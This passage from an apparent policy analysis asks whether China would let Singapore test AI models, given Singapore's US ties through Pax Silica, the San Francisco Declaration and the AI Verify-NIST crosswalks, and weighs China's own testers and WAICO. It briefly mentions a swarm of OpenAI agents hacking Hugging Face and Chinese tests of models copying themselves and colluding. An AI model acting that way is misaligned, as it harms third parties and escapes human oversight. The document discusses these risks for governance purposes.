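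Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, has been blunter. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* reports that he told Politico that by aligning their economic security policies, countries could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A Chinese official who read both accounts would have little reason to prefer Singapore's, since Helberg's government runs the coalition.

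Singapore's membership has become less conspicuous as the coalition has grown. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. One of them, Kazakhstan, has also joined WAICO, the AI organisation China launched in July 2026. At first Washington did not object to members working with China. In January, Helberg said he was not interested in a "purity test", according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026).

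But by August, American officials were considering a harder line. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to 35 countries, which called signing Pax Silica "a commitment" that members could not combine with rival initiatives. An American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have it both ways" (The Jerusalem Post). Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials might still change it. If Washington adopts that policy, Singapore will find it harder to accept China's invitation to WAICO, and a refusal would give Beijing new evidence of Singapore's alignment with Washington.

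In November 2026, Singapore and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories plan five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies, but did not impose immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

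This is more awkward for a tester between the two powers than the original declaration. Singapore would be holding both American and Chinese secrets after joining a US-led effort to protect sensitive technology, and it has no comparable public arrangement with Beijing. Most members of Pax Silica were not among the ten, so Singapore can no longer say that it is only one of many.

### How Beijing has responded to Pax Silica

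Chinese officials and state media have repeatedly criticised Pax Silica, but the Chinese government appears to have made no statement in English about Singapore's decision to sign either declaration. CGTN (2025) reported that after the December summit, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office attacked Taiwan's government for taking part and the United States for giving "Taiwan separatists" a stage. Singapore's digital ministry left Taiwan out when it told parliament which governments were at the summit.

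Chinese state media have also criticized the Philippines, which announced in April 2026 that it would join Pax Silica. In *The bill for Manila's Pax Silica 'development' is far from settled* (2026), Global Times warned that ordinary Filipinos would suffer as a result, and pointed to around 1,000 indigenous people who faced displacement by a planned manufacturing hub. The Chinese military's English-language website republished the article. However, the Philippines is a US treaty ally in a bitter maritime dispute with China, so Beijing had other reasons to single it out.

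In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the United States and the declaration's nine other signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. The article criticises Singapore only as a member of that group.

Beijing's silence about Singapore itself is hard to interpret. Chinese officials may not mind much, or they may have complained in private. They may also be holding back a complaint until it is more useful, as they seem to have done once before.

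### The Terrex seizure

On 23 November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Terrex armoured troop carriers belonging to Singapore's army. A commercial container ship was carrying the vehicles home from a training exercise in Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Its foreign ministry protested to Singapore, said it opposed any military exchanges with Taiwan, and told Singapore to respect the one-China principle.

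Singapore recognises Beijing and follows a one-China policy, but a 1975 agreement lets its troops train in Taiwan. China had known about the training and tolerated it for decades. By late 2016, however, the rest of the relationship had worsened. That July an international tribunal had rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing resented Singapore's calls for countries to respect international law there. Many observers therefore saw the seizure as punishment for that position, or for Singapore's closeness to Washington, as much as for its links with Taiwan.

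Hong Kong's authorities presented the seizure as part of a routine investigation of a shipment without the right permits, and nobody has publicly shown that Beijing ordered it. This made the seizure an effective form of pressure, because Singapore could not easily accuse China of taking its vehicles, and China could let the matter drop without admitting it had backed down.

Singapore argued that the vehicles were state property and so immune from seizure, and Lee Hsien Loong wrote to Hong Kong's chief executive asking for them back. Hong Kong announced their release on 24 January 2017, and they reached Singapore six days later. Hong Kong prosecuted the shipping company, APL, but took no action against Singapore's government. China and Singapore held their top bilateral forum in February, and Lee made an official visit to China that September. Singapore did not publicly give up its training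 in Taiwan, and the 1975 agreement is still in place.

The affair suggests that Beijing's toleration can be conditional. Chinese officials could ignore Singapore's tests of DeepSeek's R1 for years, then object to them during a quarrel about something else. They could do so without mentioning AI, for example by delaying a Singaporean company's licence in China or a planned round of the digital dialogue. Singapore would have to guess at the reason, and its testers might become more careful about what they published.

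But Taiwan is the issue on which Beijing is least willing to compromise, and a report on a chatbot's safeguards would offend it far less. The pressure also ended after about two months without any visible concession from Singapore. Beijing would presumably have kept it up for longer if it had wanted to stop the training for good.

### Leaks and slanted findings

Beijing could worry that Singapore, because of its ties to Washington, would leak what it learned about Chinese models or slant its findings to suit the United States. These two worries apply to different tests, and a safeguard against one may not address the other.

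Fear of leaks is mainly a reason not to submit unreleased models. Suppose Singapore examined an unreleased successor to R1 and correctly reported that it was nearly as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even a fair report could do China serious harm if it reached Washington. American officials would learn how far behind China was and which weaknesses its model could exploit, and they might respond by tightening export controls on chips. A single employee could leak the report without official approval.

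Slanted findings are a danger even when there is nothing to leak, as with R1. Singapore could, without saying anything false, concentrate on the tests that open-weight models tend to fail, or publish a damaging report just before neighbouring governments chose an AI supplier. It could also be too lenient with an American model, for instance by reporting that the safeguards on Mythos Preview were reliable after only light testing. Beijing would be most exposed to that kind of slant if it relied on Singapore's findings.

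Pax Silica makes the worry about slanted test results more plausible than the defence agreements do. According to Reuters, one of the coalition's aims is to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models, as well as for chips and minerals. A bad report on DeepSeek from a respected Asian tester would further that aim. The defence and cyber agreements are mostly about sharing information, so they better support the worry about leaks.

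A tester might leak results to Washington without testing Chinese models unfairly, or the reverse. A secret report on a Chinese model is useful to Washington only if it is accurate, so a tester who planned to leak results would have good reason to test honestly. A tester who wanted to embarrass DeepSeek would not need access to any secrets.

China would also have a much better chance of catching a slanted report than a leak. If Singapore published a harsh report on R1 along with its test questions, Chinese researchers could run the same tests and show where the report was unfair. They could not do this for a favourable report on an American model they could not access. China might never discover a leak, and could not undo one. Beijing could therefore reasonably let Singapore test public models, where it can check the work, and still refuse to submit unreleased ones.

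Singapore is not known to have leaked a foreign developer's model or distorted a test result to please Washington. That is mildly reassuring, but Singapore has not yet had to keep a Chinese secret of this kind.

Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. If China's best developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, Singapore could no longer test new Chinese models privately, and might be unable to test some of them at all without China's help. Beijing's toleration would then apply only to tests of older models, and the fear of leaks would matter much more.

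### Why these ties may not be decisive

The main counterargument is that Beijing has known about Singapore's ties to Washington for decades and has built a close relationship with Singapore anyway. The 1990 memorandum, the framework agreement and the F-35 purchase were all public. China and Singapore signed an expanded defence agreement in October 2019, a month after the memorandum was renewed, although a maritime observer quoted in the South China Morning Post expected China to view the renewal "with some trepidation". The two countries upgraded their diplomatic ties in 2023.

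Beijing took a similar approach to Pax Silica. On the day of the December 2025 summit, its foreign ministry announced that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, would arrive three days later for the annual bilateral council (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, 2025). Because of the time difference, the announcement probably came before the signing, but the council still concluded its agreements afterward. China could have withheld them to show displeasure.

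The events of November 2026 are stronger evidence. News of the San Francisco Declaration was out by 16 November. Xi met Wong on 20 November, and Premier Li Qiang met him the next day. During the visit, the two countries launched talks to upgrade their free trade agreement, possibly including its rules on the digital economy. Yew reports that Li and Wong also discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed the joint mapping of the two countries' AI frameworks. Beijing was therefore willing to endorse technical work on AI with Singapore within days of a declaration that a Chinese state newspaper would soon attack.

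China might even see some advantage in Singapore's American ties. A tester that Washington distrusted would have little chance of examining unreleased American models, and its findings would not persuade Washington if China needed to prove it had kept a promise. Singapore still has limited access to American developers, but probably more than any country Beijing would regard as a friend.

This reply works well against the claim that Beijing would refuse any involvement in Singapore's tests, but it is much less convincing about unreleased models. Trade agreements expose none of China's most valuable technology, and even the 2019 defence agreement did not require China to show Singapore its best weapons. Beijing seems to tolerate Singapore's ties to Washington where they do China little harm, and testing unreleased models is not obviously such a case.

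The San Francisco working groups may soon provide better evidence. If their members start sharing information about what Chinese models can do, Beijing will have a specific reason to expect leaks, rather than the mostly general suspicion it has now. If they stick to chips, data centres and theft, Singapore could more credibly promise to keep its test results confidential.

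## The case that Beijing would bypass Singapore

Beijing might have no use for Singapore's tests, even if Singapore could guarantee that Chinese results would stay secret. China has its own institutes for testing models and talks to the United States directly. In July 2026 it also founded WAICO, an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. On this view, Singapore's ties to Washington matter little, because China would use these channels first whatever Singapore did.

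Refusal and bypass could look the same from outside, but Singapore could do much more about refusal. If Chinese officials stay away because they fear leaks, Singapore might win them over by leaving the San Francisco working groups or by separating its AI testers from its cyber agencies. Those concessions would achieve nothing if the officials simply have better options. Beijing could also bypass Singapore without any quarrel, by tolerating tests of DeepSeek's R1 and continuing to send scientists to Singapore's conferences, but never submitting an unreleased model or acting on a Singaporean finding.

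### The US-China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. At their Beijing summit in May, they talked about setting up an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). But Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, reported in a 22 May headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the two countries had launched a dialogue.

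The rivalry then got worse. On 8 September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually better, model. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and Beijing called the accusation groundless.

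The talks still went ahead on 20 September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might next meet in about two months. He also said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

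Xi visited Washington later that week. On 26 September, six days after the proposal, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reports.

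In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the part of the talks closest to the work Singapore might do, because it concerns testing unreleased models. But the two countries could exchange practices without showing each other any models. American officials might explain how they measure a model's ability to write a cyberattack, for example, without giving China access to an American model or its scores.

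Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. He did not mention the exchange of testing practices in the remarks reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so it is unclear whether the exchange has started.

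Neither government appears to have given a third country any role in the alert channel, the exchange of testing practices or the military commitment. Singapore has no obvious role in two of the three. The alert channel mainly needs officials on each side who will respond. The military commitment is about how armed forces use AI, and testing a model would not show whether a general had approved a strike.

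Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only that they recognise they share some vulnerabilities. Sun expects agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures to help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. This supports the case for bypass because a trusted go-between is most useful to governments that cannot deal with each other, and Beijing and Washington have found things they can do directly despite their distrust.

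The talks have also continued despite serious provocations. The September summit came about two weeks after the distillation accusations, and the Shenzhen meeting came three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Beijing evidently has a channel for raising concerns about American models.

### China's own testers

If the exchange of testing practices goes ahead, China will not need Singapore to represent it or supply the expertise. CnAISDA is the obvious representative. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, and its main job is to speak for China in international discussions, including those with other countries' AI safety institutes (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

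CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under China's industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who helped draft Singapore's 2025 Consensus. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but they could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the state. They also found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself, though several of its members did.

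One of those members is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. CAICT staff also attended Singapore's 2026 meeting. The institute released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI.

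In July 2025 CAICT released an evaluation of how safe and secure 15 models were when used for coding. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT named the three developers but anonymised most of the results, so readers usually cannot tell whose model did badly.

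CAICT's wider report on AI safety, from November 2025, also describes a Chinese reasoning model without naming it. The model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. CAICT did name the model in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

These results suggest that China's state testers do look for problems, since they rated 11 of the 15 models as medium or high risk. The results also suggest why Beijing might prefer CAICT to Singapore. CAICT presumably knows which models did badly, so officials can press the developers to fix them without alerting foreign customers or Washington. Beijing also has much more control over an institute under one of its own ministries than over Singapore's testers.

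Anonymous results do little to help a buyer in Jakarta judge whether a particular model is safe. CAICT may be starting to offer such buyers more useful information. For its first round of tests in 2026, it invited companies to register their products, planned to test them in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate could give Chinese developers some of the commercial benefit they might otherwise seek from testing by Singapore.

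Foreign buyers would still have to decide how much weight to give the certificate. Singer and colleagues write that the quality and nature of Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear. Some test whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, which most governments would want to know. Others test for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, which hardly matters to a bank in Jakarta.

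China also has testers who work on the most serious risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member of CnAISDA, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a long set of tests including whether models can copy themselves and whether they collude with each other. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practice. If that is right, Beijing can get competent tests of its own developers' unreleased models without sending them abroad.

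China's new AI export controls may make it harder for developers to send models to Singapore for testing. Concordia AI's newsletter said in October 2026 that the controls would not mean the end of open-weight models. But if they cover unreleased models, a developer might need permission to show one to Singapore but not to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute.

### Testing the other side's models

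Each country can also test the other's public models without help. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CAISI evaluated the model's capabilities, security and safeguards itself, and compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. It also used results that Z.ai had reported. Singapore could have done similar work, but CAISI did not need its help.

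In China, Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026. Chinese officials can read Concordia AI's reports, although it is not a government tester.

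Chinese officials could find out at home how publicly available American models behave, so Beijing would learn less from Singapore's tests of public models than it might seem. Those tests could still be useful to other countries, and Singapore's work on South-east Asian languages would fill a gap.

Beijing has domestic testers, so it doesn't need Singapore to test Chinese models, released or not, or American models that are already available. But those testers can't assess unreleased American models, which Beijing would probably worry about most. CAISI could not have assessed GLM-5.2 without access to it, and Concordia AI likewise cannot examine a model that Anthropic keeps on its own computers and shows to nobody in China.

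### WAICO's purpose and members

WAICO gives Beijing an international forum of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China.

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Xi said China was answering the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said governing AI could not be left to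 a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Waico's founders included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Milev notes in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (2026) that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined. Eight more countries, including Brunei and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

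Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were already founders. Brunei and Vietnam had also signed by the end of July, bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's 11 members. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* (Hao, 2026) attributes the region's different decisions more to each country's development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners than to a division into camps. That seems plausible, given that Vietnam signed two days after the article appeared, despite its own territorial disputes with China.

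WAICO does not appear to test models. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) says WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different suppliers work together and supporting open-source AI. RCC is a regional communications body, and six of its member states helped to found WAICO. Neither RCC's summary nor the Chinese foreign ministry's mentions evaluating models or checking developers' claims.

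Common standards could still reduce demand for Singapore's tests. If WAICO's members agreed on what a safety test should cover, some of them might accept a CAICT certificate as proof that a Chinese model had passed. Alibaba could then sell to the Indonesian government without a report from Singapore. This would take years, and Indonesia might well want a second opinion on a Chinese product that a Chinese institute had approved.

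WAICO is much less of a rival to Singapore for work between the United States and China. The United States is not a member, so American developers have no reason to show WAICO their unreleased models, and Washington would probably not believe its findings about Chinese models.

### Singapore's response to the invitation

On 9 September 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the country had been invited to take part in WAICO. Her ministry said Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its broader engagements with China and other international AI initiatives (MDDI, 2026). Teo said ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the US-led coalition that Singapore had already joined.

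Teo discouraged members of parliament from comparing the two organisations one to one. She said that Singapore takes part in many groups for different purposes, and that its overall relationship with each partner matters most. She pointed out that Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. She had also joined a UN-linked AI commission with members from both countries.

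Singapore was still considering the invitation on 26 October, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), and does not appear to have announced a decision since. Joining has become riskier, and waiting may have too. AsiaOne reports that the US State Department now publicly takes the position it was drafting in August, that it will not trust a Pax Silica member that plays a substantial part in a rival initiative.

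Beijing's invitation to join WAICO counts against the strongest version of the bypass argument, because a government that saw no use for Singapore would be unlikely to invite it. But Beijing was offering Singapore membership of a Chinese-led organisation alongside dozens of other countries, which is very different from asking it to judge Chinese models. Singapore might be able to use a seat to argue for common testing methods. If it declined, WAICO could write its standards without Singapore's input.

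### Why an exchange of methods may not be enough

The main objection to the argument that Beijing would bypass Singapore is that the US-China talks do not let either government check what the other tells it. Exchanging methods helps each side run better tests, but does not show either side whether the other has run its tests honestly.

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a set of tests for cyberattack ability and promised that no company would release a model above a certain score without extra safeguards. Suppose Moonshot AI then tested the successor to its Kimi K3 model in Beijing, and the Chinese government reported a score below the limit. American officials would know how the tests were supposed to work, but not whether Moonshot had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities or had tested the model it meant to release. They would have to rely on Beijing's report unless Moonshot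 later published the model's parameters, which would let CAISI repeat the tests.

China would have the same problem with Anthropic, and probably for longer. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameters, so Chinese testers might never be able to repeat an official American test under the same conditions.

The alert channel also depends on each side being candid. If an American model caused an incident in China, the American company would often be the first to know, and both the company and Washington might be reluctant to admit it. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable but might not be used effectively, and that it left out private companies. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after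 US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Voluntary promises by companies have not worked very well either. Chinese developers have made safety commitments that closely mirror those that developers worldwide made at an AI summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. When Chinese developers renewed their domestic commitments under CnAISDA, DeepSeek was notably absent.

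An outsider currently has little to check. Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have not publicly agreed on any limit that a model could exceed. They may never do so, given Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and Bessent's view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

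If the United States and China did agree on a limit, they could try to verify it themselves. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites without needing a third country to vouch for the results. CAISI and CAICT could in principle examine each other's models in the same way.

AI may be harder to inspect directly than missiles were. An inspector could count missiles without learning how to build a better one, but properly testing a frontier model reveals what it can do and how to get past its safeguards, which is what each government would most want to hide from the other. A third party could keep the details to itself and report only whether the model had passed. This is the best reason to think that Washington and Beijing might eventually want a go-between, but it is a weaker reason to think they would choose Singapore, whose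 own leaders have proposed giving such work to an international body.

### Signs of demand for a third party

Lim and Kok report that calls for independent safety evaluations have become more urgent since July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Such calls are weak evidence that Singapore would have a role unless Washington or Beijing takes them up. Both governments could agree that developers should not evaluate their own systems, and each could still insist on using its own evaluators.

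A US-China agreement on a measurable limit would be better evidence of demand for outside testing, because each side would have a specific claim to check. Wording that provided for independent verification would be stronger evidence still. A dispute could also create demand. If American officials blamed a Chinese model for an attack and Beijing denied it, the two governments might find it easier to accept an outsider's examination than to keep accusing each other, particularly if neither wanted the dispute to affect trade.

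Beijing could show interest in Singapore well before any such agreement. The strongest sign would be a Chinese developer submitting an unreleased model to Singapore, with official approval, after CAICT had already certified it. The second test would cost money and expose secrets, so the developer and the government would have reason to allow it only if they thought Singapore's result would carry more weight abroad than CAICT's.

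The bypass argument would also be stronger if CAISI and CAICT started testing models together, or if WAICO set up a testing centre in Shanghai. The exchange of practices that Bessent described could also grow into an exchange of results, with each government gradually learning how far it could rely on the other's reports. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could say whether that exchange has begun and who is taking part.

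## What the mapping between AI Verify and the NIST framework commits Singapore to

The crosswalks between AI Verify and the NIST framework commit Singapore to very little. They are tables that help companies compare two voluntary frameworks, and they give Washington no say over how Singapore tests an AI model or what it reports. Beijing would have better reason to worry about who helps Singapore write its tests, because American companies have more influence over that work than Chinese companies do.

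### How the 2023 crosswalk works

NIST and IMDA released their first crosswalk in October 2023. It is a three-page table with two columns. In the left column, NIST (2023) lists 19 categories from its own framework, grouped under four functions:

- Govern: how an organisation sets up its policies and responsibilities for AI risk.
- Map: what a system is for, and whom it might affect.
- Measure: how the organisation tests for risks and tracks them.
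- Manage: what it does about the risks it finds.

The right column gives the matching items in AI Verify, mostly as numbers. Each of AI Verify's 11 principles has several criteria, and each criterion has one or more processes for checking it. "Safety 4.3.1" means the first process under criterion 4.3, which belongs to the fourth principle, safety. A shorter number, such as "Security 5.5", means that every process under that criterion is relevant, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank.

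The first row, GOVERN 1, is about whether an organisation's policies and practices for handling AI risks are in place, transparent and effective. The table sets 17 AI Verify items against it. Six of them come from these three principles:

| AI Verify principle | What the principle asks for | Items set against GOVERN 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Appropriate information for people the system affects | 1.1.1 |
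| Reproducibility | Consistent output, and the ability to replicate the system | 3.2.1, 3.11.1, 3.14.1 |
| Safety | Risk assessments, and action on known risks | 4.1.1, 4.3.1 |

The other 11 items concern security, robustness, fairness, data governance, human oversight and "organisational considerations", a heading that is not one of the 11 principles.

Suppose a Singaporean bank has used AI Verify on its loan-approval system, and an American partner asks whether the bank follows the NIST framework. The bank can look up GOVERN 1 and reuse the records it gathered for those 17 items. It still has to judge whether the records are good enough, because the table only shows which ones are relevant.

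The matches are also fairly loose. FPF points out that one AI Verify process on accountability, 9.1.1, is matched to both GOVERN 4, on organisational culture, and GOVERN 5, on dealing with outside parties. NIST's framework helps an organisation manage risk, while AI Verify checks a particular system and the practices around it.

The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, which is the most important fact about it for a country that might test Chinese models. According to FPF, NIST's framework has no testing software, so there was nothing to match the tests to. A company can still use the tests to follow NIST's advice. For example, NIST suggests measuring whether a system performs equally well for different groups of people, and AI Verify's software can calculate that. But NIST's framework does not specify which calculation Singapore should use or what score is acceptable.

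In 2023 AI Verify was not designed for generative AI, so the first crosswalk did not apply to any tests Singapore might run on a chatbot, let alone tests of whether a frontier model could attack a computer network.

### What the 2025 crosswalk added

The second crosswalk came out in May 2025, together with the version of AI Verify that covers generative AI. The year before, NIST had published a "Generative AI Profile," which suggests actions for managing risks that generative AI creates or worsens. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches more than 200 of those actions to AI Verify's checks.

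The new table is much more detailed than the old one because it starts from single actions instead of broad categories. It matches NIST's action GV-1.2-001, for instance, to two transparency checks and one data governance check. But the matches are still approximate. The table matches four consecutive actions, GV-3.2-001 to GV-3.2-004, to the same accountability check, so a company could not assume that completing the check had dealt with all four.

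IMDA says the crosswalk is meant to help organisations align their work with American and Singaporean recommendations. The AI Verify Foundation adds that it should make it easier for businesses operating in both countries to meet their AI safety obligations. The foundation also says the crosswalk reaffirms the "alignment" between the two countries' frameworks, a word that might worry Beijing.

American thinking may well have influenced the new version of AI Verify. Singapore launched the original in May 2022, eight months before NIST issued its framework, so the original did not simply copy it. For generative AI, NIST published its suggestions first. IMDA's staff could read them before finishing their own checks and were working with NIST on the crosswalk, so they probably did not ignore them.

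That is a weaker form of dependence than an obligation, and easier to detect. AI Verify is public, so Chinese experts can read its checks and object to any that seem designed to favour American companies.

### What the crosswalks leave out

Neither crosswalk creates mutual recognition, an arrangement in which each government accepts the other's test results. A US agency could still refuse to look at a company's AI Verify report, and Singapore could ignore a company's claim that it followed the NIST framework.

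The crosswalks do not set a shared pass mark either. AI Verify does not pass or fail systems, so Singapore had no pass mark to match with an American one.

The crosswalks also do not require anyone to share data. They contain no procedure for sending a report to NIST, and a company that runs AI Verify on its own premises does not have to show IMDA the results. If the Singapore AISI tested an unreleased Chinese model, the crosswalks would give American officials no right to see its findings.

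The crosswalk gives Washington no control over test results. If Singapore published a favourable report on DeepSeek's R1, NIST could not use the crosswalk to have it changed. If NIST rewrote its framework, the crosswalk would become outdated, but AI Verify would stay the same until IMDA chose to revise it.

However, the two governments announced wider cooperation on AI when they released the first crosswalk in October 2023. They did so at a dialogue on critical technology in Washington, co-chaired by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser. They said they intended to launch an AI Governance Group to "deepen information exchanges" and would do more joint technical work on AI safety and security, including testing, validation and certification, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023).

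These plans give Beijing a better argument than the crosswalk does. Officials who regularly exchange information about AI safety might discuss what one of them had learned about a Chinese model, and joint work on certification could eventually lead to mutual recognition. But the plans were general, and MDDI mentions no duty to share test results. A Chinese official would learn more about how much Singapore tells Washington from the group's agenda than from the crosswalk.

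Judging by the crosswalk table, work that a company does for one country's framework can save it some effort on the other's. The ministry's announcement may have caused some of the confusion by saying the crosswalk had made the two frameworks "interoperable", which could suggest that an approval in one country now counts in the other.

### Crosswalks with other countries

Singapore is one of several places with a crosswalk to the NIST framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes tables for Japanese and South Korean guidance, several international standards and the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when NIST compared it with its framework in January 2023. That comparison does not imply that Washington controls European AI law.

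Outside organisations can write the crosswalk tables. Microsoft and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, each supplied one. NIST staff check that each submission describes the NIST framework accurately, but NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

Singapore's first crosswalk was more political than most of these, because the US and Singaporean governments produced it together and announced it at a high-level meeting. It was the first crosswalk either had completed with another government. A Chinese official might also notice that NIST's list includes no Chinese framework, and that the Asian countries on it, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, are all American security partners.

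Singapore also has a mapping with China, which officials from both countries completed in November 2026. How useful it is depends on which documents it compares and how closely. An obvious candidate on the Chinese side is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and later revised. It sorts AI risks into types and sets out countermeasures for them, so a detailed mapping would match those countermeasures to AI Verify's numbered checks.

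Some of that work would be harder than it was with NIST. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which AI Verify treats as separate principles, so officials would have to decide which principle each Chinese countermeasure belonged to. They would also need to state where one side had no equivalent, because a table that hid such gaps would make the two countries' approaches look more alike than they are. For example, China tests models for output that it considers harmful to the country's image, and AI Verify has no principle devoted to that.

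The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, could make the comparison easier because all three countries already work with it. Microsoft's crosswalk links it to the NIST framework, and Singapore has a national programme for adopting it. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and several partners have published a model that extends the standard and assesses how well companies use AI, according to *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China.

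With mappings to both sides, a company could in theory trace an item in the NIST framework to AI Verify and from there to a Chinese document, but each loose match would make the next one less reliable. The result might help the company organise its paperwork for two governments, but it would not show either government what a model can do.

### American influence over the tests

Beijing could reasonably care more about NIST's involvement in the mapping than about its contents. IMDA is working with the US agency that houses CAISI, which has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

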